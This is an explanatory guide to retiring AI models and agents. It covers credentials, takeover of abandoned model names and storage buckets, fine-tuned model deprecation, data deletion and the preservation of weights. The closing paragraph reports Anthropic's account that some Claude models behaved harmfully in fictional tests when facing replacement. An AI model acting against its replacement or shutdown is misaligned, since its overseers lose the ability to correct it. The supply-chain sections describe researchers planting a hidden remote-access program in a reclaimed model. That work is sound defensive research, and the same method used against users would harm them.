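The method relies on an identity that the program already has. For example, a program running on AWS or Google Cloud can get a signed statement of its identity from that platform. It sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature, compares the contents with rules the operator has set and returns a temporary token. The token lasts an hour by default, and the operator can set its life to between 60 seconds and 24 hours. Anthropic's software fetches the next token automatically. Developers therefore have no permanent Claude key that they could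 paste into a file or a support request.

Short-lived tokens protect against someone who copies a token, but do little about a program that nobody has switched off. A forgotten agent can keep proving its identity and receiving a new token every hour for years. To end its access, the operator has to delete the rule that matches the agent or archive its service account, which is as easy to forget as revoking a key.

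A program can also keep using an old key, without any error, after a developer sets up temporary tokens. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the company's software looks for a key in the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` before it tries the tokens, so it uses the old key if the variable is still set. Running `ant auth status` on the machine shows which credential the program uses. The developer should remove the variable everywhere, check again and then delete the key.

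The program may also use a fixed password or key to sign in to its cloud platform and get temporary tokens. A thief who steals that password or key can request as many tokens as they like.

An agent's OAuth grant needs a limit on idle time and a limit on the whole permission, because a retired agent may be switched off or still running unnoticed. Watson gives an example in which an application must use its refresh token at least every seven days and the user's approval lasts for ten days. If someone switches the application off, the seven-day limit ends its access. If it keeps running, each use restarts the seven days, and only the ten-day limit will stop it.

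Short limits can break infrequent work. If the tax job had its own mailbox grant, any idle limit under 92 days would cancel its token between quarterly runs. The company would do better with an idle limit of about 100 days and an approval that somebody has to renew each year, if its mail provider offers them. Under Watson's proposal, services would notify applications when a limit is approaching, so that they could ask the user to renew in time. The proposal, which was a working draft in May 2026, would still allow services to issue tokens that never expire.

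Temporary Claude tokens don't change how the agent reaches its other services. If the invoice company replaced its Claude key with hourly tokens, the old agent's mailbox grant, accounting account and payment key would still work.

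## Model names and storage addresses that someone else can claim

Suppose the invoice company revokes the old agent's credentials and then deletes `invoice-agent-rules`, the Amazon S3 bucket (a named storage container) from which the agent read its payment rules. Any other AWS customer can then create a bucket with the same name. If the tax job still reads its rules from that address, it will follow whatever rules the new owner puts there.

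A program that still requests the old name receives whatever files the host now has under it, so the name's new owner can supply those files without stealing a password. Model repositories, web domains and software packages can have this weakness. When Google redirects an old Gemini name, it still controls the name, whereas in these cases a stranger does.

### How a model name changes hands

Hugging Face hosts many models that anyone can download. Programs ask for a model by its author and name, such as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, a fictional example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. The download can include code as well as weights, so a malicious replacement can do more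 than give bad answers.

If DentalAI deletes its account, requests for the model fail with error 404. If a stranger then registers the name `DentalAI` and uploads a model called `toothfAIry`, the requests start succeeding again. An engineer investigating the errors might assume that the publisher had fixed the problem.

A takeover is harder to notice if DentalAI first transfers the model to another account, perhaps because another company has bought it. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, using status code 307. Programs keep working, so their developers have little reason to update the name. If DentalAI later deletes its old account and a stranger claims it, the stranger's model replaces the redirect, and users get that model without seeing an error.

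### What Unit 42 tested

Google and Microsoft both offer Hugging Face models through their own cloud catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. Google's catalogue, part of its Vertex AI service, still marked some of these models as verified for deployment.

For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned author name and uploaded a model under the original model name. The model contained a hidden program that connected to their server and let them run commands. When they deployed the model on Vertex AI, they got into the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they gained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They removed the hidden program after each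 demonstration.

The study also found claimable models on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and claimable names in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub. It proves that the attack works but doesn't say how many models in the cloud catalogues were affected or how many people were using them.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A stranger who claims a name before the next scan might still go undetected, because the author would appear to exist again. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither their study nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions any change at either company.

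### Eight million requests to abandoned buckets

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began looking for abandoned S3 buckets that software or documentation still mentioned. It focused on ones that governments, large companies and major open-source projects appeared to have used. According to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, the team registered about 150 of them through the ordinary AWS form and logged every request they received. This cost a little over $400.

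The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months, or about 53,000 each on average. The requests came from government networks in the US, the UK, Poland, Australia, South Korea and other countries, and from military networks, banks, universities and security companies. Programs requested software updates, virtual machine images and configurations for VPN servers, which control remote access to a company's network.

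Some of these addresses had been out of date for years. One open-source project removed a storage bucket's address from its documentation in March 2015, yet watchTowr still saw requests for the project's installer. Requests for files belonging to Houseparty, a social app that closed in 2021, came from nearly 3,000 IP addresses.

watchTowr only logged these 8 million requests, so they show opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks. Some of the programs would have rejected a fake file. For instance, the Linux update tools `apt` and `yum` check that the publisher has cryptographically signed what they download. Other programs would have run an unsigned file without checking it, and watchTowr doesn't say how many requests came from each group. It also chose buckets likely to have many users, so a small company's old bucket would probably attract far fewer requests.

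AWS took over most of the buckets after the study and blocked anyone else from using their names. Schneier, in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that when a publisher loses its update address, it also loses its usual way to send users a fix.

### Real attacks

Attackers have used abandoned names outside these demonstrations. In 2023, somebody claimed a deleted bucket that had supplied part of `bignum`, a JavaScript package. Checkmarx's *Hijacking S3 Buckets* explains that versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 downloaded a compiled file from the bucket during installation. The attacker's version of the file did the same work as the original but also stole passwords and environment variables. The newest version of the package, 0.13.1, didn't use the bucket, so the attack reached people who had stayed on older versions.

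Another attack used AgreeTo, a meeting scheduler for Microsoft Outlook. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that it was the first malicious Outlook add-in found in use. An Outlook add-in is a web page that opens beside the user's email. After AgreeTo's developer abandoned the project, its address on Vercel became available. According to the security company Koi, an attacker claimed the address and put a fake Microsoft login page there. Koi found more than 4,000 stolen sets of credentials.

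Microsoft had approved AgreeTo in December 2022 and still listed it in its store. The add-in still had permission to read and change users' email. The attacker used only the fake login page, but could have used that permission too. An abandoned agent carries the same risk if it loads its instructions from an address that someone else can claim and still has access to a mailbox.

Python packages have had similar problems. The developer of `pingdomv3` removed it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, on 30 March 2024. Another developer soon took the name and published a malicious version, according to DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers*. OSV's *MAL-2024-5479* (2024), an entry in a public malware database, lists the reuse of a removed name among its reasons for classifying the package as malicious. To protect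 some popular abandoned names, researchers published empty packages under them, which people or programs downloaded nearly 200,000 times in three months.

None of these attacks involved a model repository, and neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek reports one that did. Such an attack could be hard to spot, because a malicious model could keep giving normal answers, just as the fake `bignum` file kept working normally.

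### Data sent to an old address

Programs also send data to buckets. If the invoice company deletes the bucket that stores its agent's logs but leaves the logging service switched on, a stranger who claims the bucket's name might receive logs containing suppliers' names and bank details.

Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes tests of this technique on three cloud platforms. On Google Cloud and AWS, data kept flowing after the researchers deleted a bucket and created another with the same name in a different account. Azure stopped other organisations from reusing a storage name for several days, so the researchers could redirect data only between subscriptions within the same organisation. Google has since changed how its services handle these destinations. Unit 42 had not seen a real attacker use the technique when it published the research in June 2026.

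The company should therefore turn off everything that writes to or reads from a bucket before giving up the bucket's name.

### What the publisher should keep

The publisher can prevent a takeover by keeping the name. AWS recommends emptying an unused bucket but keeping it, and blocking requests to it if necessary. An empty bucket costs very little, but someone has to keep the AWS account open and make sure nobody deletes the bucket in a later cleanup. Keeping a web domain also means paying regular renewal fees. A publisher that transfers its models on Hugging Face should keep the old author account. Python publishers can archive a package on PyPI instead of removing it.

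Since March 2026, AWS customers have also been able to create buckets with reserved names that end with their account number, the region and `-an`, as in `invoice-agent-rules-111122223333-us-west-2-an`. No other account can claim such a name, even after the customer deletes the bucket, according to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*.

AWS can't rename buckets, so the invoice company would have to create a new one, copy the files and update every program that uses the old address. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* recommends monitoring the old bucket until requests stop, then keeping it for a grace period, with 14 days as a reasonable default. The tax job can go 92 days between requests, so this test could miss it. AWS says the safest choice is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, which makes more sense here than trying to prove that nobody needs it.

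### What the host can prevent

A host can stop strangers from claiming old names by never reissuing them, but useful names then stay unavailable even when nobody needs them any more. According to CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026), PyPI normally blocks the name of a package that its administrators remove as malicious, but lets others reuse the name if the owner removes the package.

Hosts also have to decide how to handle renames. GitHub doesn't redirect calls to an action (a reusable step in an automated workflow) after the owner renames its repository. Workflows that use the action fail with "repository not found", so users at least find out that they need to update them. GitHub advises owners to create a new repository and archive the old one instead of renaming it.

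Hugging Face's redirects avoid that interruption but can leave users relying on a name that the publisher no longer controls. In March 2025, *Repository Settings* explained how to transfer a model but didn't warn publishers about giving up the old account name. Hugging Face could keep existing programs working without letting a stranger take them over by refusing to reissue any account name that still has redirects.

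### Pinning, hashes and internal copies

Users can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model, which is called pinning. On Hugging Face, the safest identifier is the commit hash, a long string calculated from the files and their history. A stranger can copy the author and model names but can't practically produce different files with the same hash. Hugging Face requires the full hash, not the common seven-character abbreviation.

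An ordinary version number doesn't give the same protection. A developer removed their Python package `umap` from PyPI, and someone else then took the name and uploaded a different file with the same version number. PyPI allowed this because the new file was in another package format.

| What the program uses | If the publisher deletes the original | If a stranger claims the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Error | Loads the stranger's model |
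| Name and version label | Error | May load the stranger's model, if it has the same label |
| Name and full commit hash | Error | Error, because the new repository lacks that commit |
| Name, then a hash check on the downloaded file | Error | Rejects the changed file |
| Internal copy | Keeps working | Keeps working |

Pinning ensures that a program gets either the files its developer chose or nothing, but it doesn't keep a copy of those files. If the invoice company replaced its classifier with a pinned open model and the publisher deleted the original, the next server that needed to download the model would get an error. The company would avoid a malicious model, but it might have no way to sort its invoices.

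A program can also hash a file it downloads from a bucket or website and compare the result with a hash the developer saved earlier. The saved hash has to come from somewhere other than the download address, because a stranger who controls that address could replace both the file and its hash. Every file the program fetches needs this check. In the `bignum` attack, pinning version 0.13.0 would have kept the package's own code from changing, but not the file that the package downloaded from the bucket.

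Python developers often save package versions and hashes in a lock file. `umap` users who kept their old lock files continued to get the original package. Anyone who regenerated the file while the stranger controlled the name could have saved the stranger's version and hash instead. Someone should review changes to lock files, even though a program writes them.

Sometimes a pinned file remains available after its publisher removes it. CERT.at created a test package and removed it from PyPI's test site, but could still install it using a lock file made by the package manager `uv`, because the lock file contained the file's direct address. PyPI had removed the package's listing but not the file. Developers downloaded the removed `umap` file more than 1,000 times in early 2026, mostly through `uv`. This kept their projects working, but the same behaviour can keep a malicious package available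 after PyPI removes it.

An internal copy is more dependable. The user downloads the model, scans it for malicious code and stores it somewhere they control. Storage is usually inexpensive, since a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 GB. Maintenance is the larger burden, because the publisher's corrections won't arrive automatically and somebody has to decide when to test and install them.

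Before relying on any of these protections, users should search their code for model names and download addresses. Saraf and Balassiano found claimable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, which a search of only the main program would miss. For each Hugging Face model, users should check whether the name redirects and whether the original author still has an account. For an S3 bucket, a program can include the expected owner's account number in its request, which AWS will refuse if someone else now owns the bucket. The invoice company should add that check to the tax job before April.

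## What becomes of fine-tuned models, their data and their records

The invoice company's classifier will stop working on 14 January 2027, but OpenAI keeps uploaded training files until the customer deletes them. This company's files contain invoices with suppliers' names, addresses and bank details.

### Why a fine-tuned model ends with its base

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves those weights unchanged and learns a small set of corrections to add to them. Suppose one layer of the base model is a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The fine-tuned layer is *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The corrections work only with the base model they were trained on.

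Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a complete model, which could in principle run without the original. But customers of closed models usually can't get a copy of it. OpenAI, for example, gives the customer a model ID to use in requests when training finishes, and keeps the weights on its own computers.

OpenAI told customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". The rest of that sentence is about ownership of business data, so OpenAI was not promising to keep the models running. In May 2026, OpenAI added a note that fine-tuned models would be available "until their base models are deprecated". "Deprecated" must mean shut down, because GPT-4.1 mini has been deprecated since 14 October and its fine-tuned versions still work.

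A provider that keeps the base weights can serve fine-tuned versions for longer than the base model, so retiring both on the same date is a choice. OpenAI made an exception in September 2024, when it shut down a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but left its fine-tuned versions available, according to a developer in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated*.

### OpenAI's dates and Microsoft's

Microsoft ends training and deployment separately. After training ends, customers can still deploy and use the models they have already trained.

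| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Microsoft, as listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model stops | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| Training ends for new customers | 7 May 2026 | With the base model |
| Training ends for existing customers | 6 January 2027 | No earlier than 14 April 2027 |
| Fine-tuned models stop | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Microsoft said it granted an earlier extension because not every customer had time to retrain and evaluate a model in the few months before retirement. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the deployment end date for GPT-4o, but by June Microsoft listed 1 October 2027. Operators should therefore take the date from the current list, not from an announcement.

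OpenAI closed fine-tuning in stages. On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. For example, an organisation that ran its only fine-tuned model on 5 April and 5 July would have lost the right to retrain it three days before the second run.

Microsoft's later date doesn't help the invoice company, because it can't move its classifier to Microsoft and, as a new customer, can't retrain GPT-4.1 mini there.

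### Replacing the classifier

The company can't fine-tune GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini. In June, OpenAI listed only three models for this kind of training, all from the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled one of them, GPT-4.1 nano, to shut down on 23 October along with its fine-tuned versions, and named GPT-5.6 Luna as the substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page doesn't list fine-tuning as a supported feature, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page marks fine-tuning "Not supported". The company could still retrain GPT-4.1 mini on 5 January, but the result would work for only nine days.

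A customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. The training fee is lost once the model stops, but the labelled examples are still valuable, and preparing them may well have taken more staff time than anything else.

The company should first try GPT-6 Luna without fine-tuning, by putting the invoice category definitions and a few dozen examples in the prompt. If the results are good enough, the company won't need another fine-tuned model that could later be retired.

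If they aren't, the company can train a small open model on the same examples. Microsoft lists Llama, Phi and Mistral models for fine-tuning and gives the example of Co-Star Group, which fine-tuned the small model Ministral-3B for home searches on Homes.com. A hosted version can still stop working when the host withdraws it. To avoid that, the company has to download the trained weights or train the model on a computer it controls. A conventional text classifier is also worth testing, because sorting invoices into a handful of categories may not need a language model.

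Whatever it chooses, the company has until 14 January to run the old classifier on a set of invoices it kept out of training. It should save every answer as well as the total score. Suppose only the old classifier is right on nine of the test invoices, and only the new one is right on six. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 60% of the time, so the test gives little reason to prefer the old one. A split at least as uneven as 14 to one would happen about once in a thousand times. The company can't do this calculation without the individual answers.

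### What to keep for a rebuild

| Keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | They can train or test any later model |
| Test examples kept out of training | They show whether a replacement works on invoices it hasn't seen |
| Category definitions and the prompt | A new model needs the same instructions |
| Base model name, training method and settings | They explain how the company got the old results |
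| The old model's answers and scores | Nobody can produce them after shutdown |

The settings include the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the learning rate and the seed, a number that controls random choices during training. OpenAI says that repeating a job with the same seed and settings should give the same result, with rare exceptions. Getting the same result requires the same base model, so the seed will be almost no use after January. The other settings are at best a starting point, since a different model may need different ones.

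OpenAI also saves checkpoints, which are versions of the fine-tuned model from the last three passes through the training data. They run on OpenAI's servers and stop working when the base model is retired, so they are no use as a backup.

If a company didn't export its test results before OpenAI's Evals service closed but still has the test invoices, it can run the invoices through its classifier again until 14 January.

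### Where the data remains

Retiring a model doesn't trigger the deletion of a customer's data. OpenAI sets separate periods for each kind:

| Data at OpenAI | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Training files, training jobs, conversations, agents, evals and vector stores (searchable collections of embeddings) | Until the customer deletes them |
| Stored responses | At least 30 days by default |
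| Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| Data from the Assistants API | 30 days after the customer deletes it; indefinitely otherwise |

The last row is easy to overlook because OpenAI scheduled the Assistants API for shutdown on 26 August 2026. If a customer moved to the newer API without deleting old conversations, OpenAI may still be storing them.

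The invoice company should also look for invoices in the Claude agent's sessions and memory, the December test system, program logs, staff laptops and backups. It should check the index used to find duplicate invoices too, because such indexes often store the original text beside each embedding.

### Personal data inside the model

The fine-tuned model may itself contain personal data. This could include details that appear in the training inputs but not in the answers the model learns to give, such as a supplier's name in text that a classifier learns to categorize. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation.

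One of their tests used 26,306 private reports on hospital patients in Germany. The researchers trained small open models to write follow-up plans, then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a training report and the name's first letter. They counted how often the model completed the name correctly.

| Model | Correct completions before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15 different names) | 91 (15) |
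| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The reports were private, so the correct answers in the "before" column were probably mostly lucky guesses, which are easier when the first letter is given and the name is common. Only an increase suggests that the model memorised names in training. The 1B model gave more than three times as many correct answers after training, but no more distinct names. The two largest models in the table gave fewer. These results show that fine-tuned models can memorise names, but not that all of them do.

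In another test, closer to the invoice company's case, the researchers trained a model to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents into 52 categories. Fine-tuning on this data increased the leakage of every type of personal data they checked. The results for the real medical data were mixed, and fine-tuning sometimes made dates and postal codes harder to extract.

How often a name appeared in the hospital reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. A company therefore can't assume that the name of a supplier who sent only one invoice is safe from extraction.

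An attacker may not need the original document to extract personal data from a fine-tuned model. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that knowing a person's name and a little about their circumstances could make it substantially easier to recover other details, such as an email address or date of birth. Their attack needed the probabilities the model assigned to each token, which not every service reveals.

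Neither study tested GPT-4.1 mini, and few outsiders could query a classifier that only the company uses. The risk is probably small, but the company gains nothing by keeping the model once its replacement works. OpenAI says it will disable fine-tuned models when the base shuts down, but disabling a model isn't the same as erasing it. The company should delete its classifier before 14 January, while it can still send a request to confirm that the model is gone. OpenAI will decide separately what to do with the base weights.

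When the company trains a replacement, it can swap names and account numbers in the training data for placeholders such as "SUPPLIER" and "ACCOUNT". The classifier shouldn't need the real ones, and leaving them out prevents it from memorising them.

### Deleting data so that nobody can recover it

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it, leaving the contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on AI systems that use personal data, describes two stronger methods. A company can overwrite the storage if it controls the hardware, or use cryptographic erasure on rented cloud storage, where it can't reach the disks.

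To use cryptographic erasure, a company encrypts the data from the start and stores the key separately. When it no longer needs the data, it destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted files may remain on disks and in backups for years, but nobody can read them.

The method fails if someone has an unencrypted copy or another copy of the key. If the invoice company encrypts its training file and destroys the key, this doesn't affect the copy it uploaded to OpenAI or one that an employee downloaded to a laptop. If the same key protects the accounting system, destroying it would also make the company's books unreadable, so each dataset that may need deleting needs its own key. As with the Claude API key, the company should disable the key for the old agent's files in January but not destroy it until the tax job has run on 5 April.

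Microsoft lets customers copy a fine-tuned model to another region or subscription, and the copy keeps working after they delete the original. Whoever retires the model therefore has to list its copies before deleting anything.

Backups usually hold many systems' data, so removing one file from each may be impractical. The company can let backups expire on their normal schedule if it restricts access to them and keeps a list of what it deleted. Anyone who restores an old backup can then delete the same items again.

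### Laws that require deletion and laws that require records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data when they no longer need it for its purpose. Personal data includes a sole trader's bank details and an employee's name on an invoice, but not a limited company's bank details. If a person asks for erasure, the organisation normally has one month to respond and can extend that by two months for complex requests. When a service ends, a provider that processes personal data for a customer must delete or return it, as the customer chooses. A contract can set a shorter deadline or require written proof.

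Other laws require organisations to keep things:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
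| Tax law | Most businesses | Invoices and accounts | Usually several years, depending on the country |
| Litigation hold | Anyone in a lawsuit or expecting one | Relevant evidence | Until the duty to preserve it ends |

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not sorting a company's own invoices. After a postponement in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Providers must keep a high-risk system's documentation for ten years after its launch, even if they retire it sooner. If a provider launches a system in 2028 and retires it in 2030, it has to keep the documentation until 2038.

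New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers only large developers of the most advanced models, so the invoice company has no duties under it. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required a developer to keep its full safety protocol and test records for as long as it deployed a model, plus five years. The five years therefore began when the developer retired the model. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to follow California's SB 53 more closely. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from their published safety documents. A developer should check the retention period in New York's amended text, not in summaries of the 2025 version.

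A litigation hold can override a deletion schedule. If a supplier sues because the old agent paid the wrong account, the company has to stop deleting the relevant sessions, instructions and payment records, including anything set to expire automatically. A provider may also have to keep a customer's data because of a dispute that doesn't involve the customer. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected many API customers who had no part in the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under it ended that September.

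Duties to keep data and duties to delete it conflict less often than they seem to. GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, but they cover only the necessary data. Tax law may require a company to keep an invoice in its accounts, but that doesn't justify keeping copies in a training file, an agent's memory, a search index and a test system.

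### Separating the records from the data

A retirement record can prove what the company did without repeating anyone's details. It can include the model's name and dates, the training settings, the number of examples, the category definitions, the overall test scores, what the company deleted and when, and who approved the deletion. If the record needs to refer to a particular invoice, an internal reference number is enough, since the invoice itself is in the accounting system.

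Replacing an account number with its hash doesn't make it anonymous. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. A hash of the whole training file is much safer and still lets the company show which file it used.

The labelled examples are harder to classify, because the company wants them for a rebuild but has to limit how long it keeps personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep one copy with names, addresses and account numbers replaced, restrict who can open it, and delete the other copies. Someone may still be identifiable from an unusual amount or description in the remaining copy, so it needs a review date.

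| Item | Action | When |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier's answers and scores | Save them | Before 14 January |
| Fine-tuned classifier and its training file at OpenAI | Delete both | After the replacement passes its tests, but before 14 January |
| Cleaned examples and test cases | Keep one copy | Review each January |
| Old Claude agent's sessions and memory | Save what the successor or the auditors need, then delete the rest | After the tax run on 5 April |
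| Old search index | Delete it | After the new index passes its tests |
| Backups | Let them expire | On the normal schedule |
| Invoices and payment records | Keep them in the accounting system | For the period tax law sets |
| Retirement record | Keep it apart from the data | As long as an auditor or a court might need it |

Before starting on this list, the company should ask its lawyer or data protection officer whether any litigation holds or erasure requests are open, because a deletion that breaks a hold usually can't be undone.

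## Whether to keep, delete or go on serving the old weights

The invoice company can delete its own classifier, but it doesn't control the weights of Claude Opus 4.5. After 22 January 2027, Anthropic will decide who, if anyone, can run that model again.

A provider has five main choices:

| Choice | Who can run the model | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Nobody, until the provider restores it | Yes |
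| Restricted research access | Approved people, on the provider's computers | Yes |
| Continued public access | Customers | Yes |
| Public release | Anyone who downloads the weights | No |
| Destruction | Nobody | No |

Public release and destruction are permanent, so they need stronger reasons than the other three options. A provider that isn't sure can store the weights and decide later, as long as nobody steals them first.

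### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it deprecates. For the report, staff interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses about future models, but Anthropic didn't promise to act on them.

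Anthropic first tried the retirement interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, and Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers afterwards. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months, in response to its request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Staff review each essay and post it unedited. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and hasn't promised the same for every model. On its deprecations page, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some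 point".

The Decoder reports that Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, also includes the promise to keep the weights.

OpenAI's clearest statement on keeping old weights came when GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman posted that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a policy covering its other models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) mentions preserved weights in its summary of Anthropic's policy but not in its summary of OpenAI's.

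Google doesn't seem to have said whether it keeps the weights of retired Gemini models, and Google Cloud's phrase "permanently deactivated" doesn't make this clear. In a forum post titled *Proposal*, a developer asked Google to release the Gemini 2.5 weights under a licence for research and preservation.

A company may keep all its old weights without saying so, since storage is cheap. But researchers and customers can't plan around a copy that the company has never confirmed.

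### Research that nobody can repeat

Retiring a model can prevent other scientists from checking published results that relied on it. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most frequently used models. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already retired when the paper came out or was due to retire within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement.

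The 42% figure is probably too low now. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that both will shut down on 14 January 2027. Including them could raise the share to as much as 58%, depending on how many of those papers appeared in the two years before the shutdown. The study itself used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud to read the abstracts, and Microsoft retired that version from standard deployments in March 2026.

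Researchers can repeat an experiment on a retired model only if the provider gives them some form of access to it, so keeping the weights in sealed storage isn't enough. They also need the original prompts and settings, which many papers leave out. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open models for work that others will need to reproduce over a long period, and archiving the weights with the paper.

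### Harm that comes to light later

Suppose that in 2029 a supplier claims the invoice company's old agent held back invoices from firms with foreign names. The company's records show which invoices the agent held, but not whether it would have paid the same invoice under another name. To find out, an investigator would have to give Opus 4.5 pairs of invoices that differed only in the supplier's name.

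The EU AI Act doesn't guarantee that an investigator can do this, even for a high-risk system. As Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, the act requires providers to keep documents and logs, but not to keep the model in working order. Anthropic's commitments don't give outsiders a right to have a model restored either.

A recommended replacement can be a poor substitute for the old model. Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed Siddiqui's earlier tests, in which four open models each approved or declined the same 50 cases. Two of the models were Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as Llama's replacement. They disagreed on 19 cases. Llama approved 23 of the 50, and GPT-OSS approved only 6.

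Random variation explains little of this difference. Each model was tested on every case three times, and its decision changed between runs in only about 2% of cases. The newer model had a longer output limit and a setting that controlled its reasoning, which may account for some of the disagreement. Fifty cases are too few to estimate how often replacements disagree in general, but they show that an investigator shouldn't assume the new model would have made the old one's decisions.

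### Users who want the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*. Altman called the sudden removal of models that people depended on a mistake, in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). OpenAI couldn't have restored the model if it had destroyed the weights on launch day.

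OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and many users campaigned to keep it. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said there was no equivalent alternative.

Archiving the weights without serving the model would do little for these users. Among posts that included a specific demand, 42% included a request for access to GPT-4o, while only 3.5% included one for long-term preservation or a way to run it independently. The study covers people who joined a campaign and averaged ten posts each, so it can't show how many ordinary users felt the same. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories, and Wu hasn't finished checking how reliably it did so.

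The campaign also shows why a provider needs to keep more than one version of a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o stayed in the API after the company removed it from ChatGPT. But four days after that removal, OpenAI withdrew `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API name for the version in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, so it lacks the later changes that ChatGPT users were used to. An archive with one set of weights labelled "GPT-4o" could easily contain the wrong version.

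### Model welfare and the critics of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's other reasons concern the models themselves. It reports that some Claude models behaved harmfully in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. It hopes treating retirement differently will make later models less likely to do this, but it hasn't published evidence that the promise has changed any model's behaviour.

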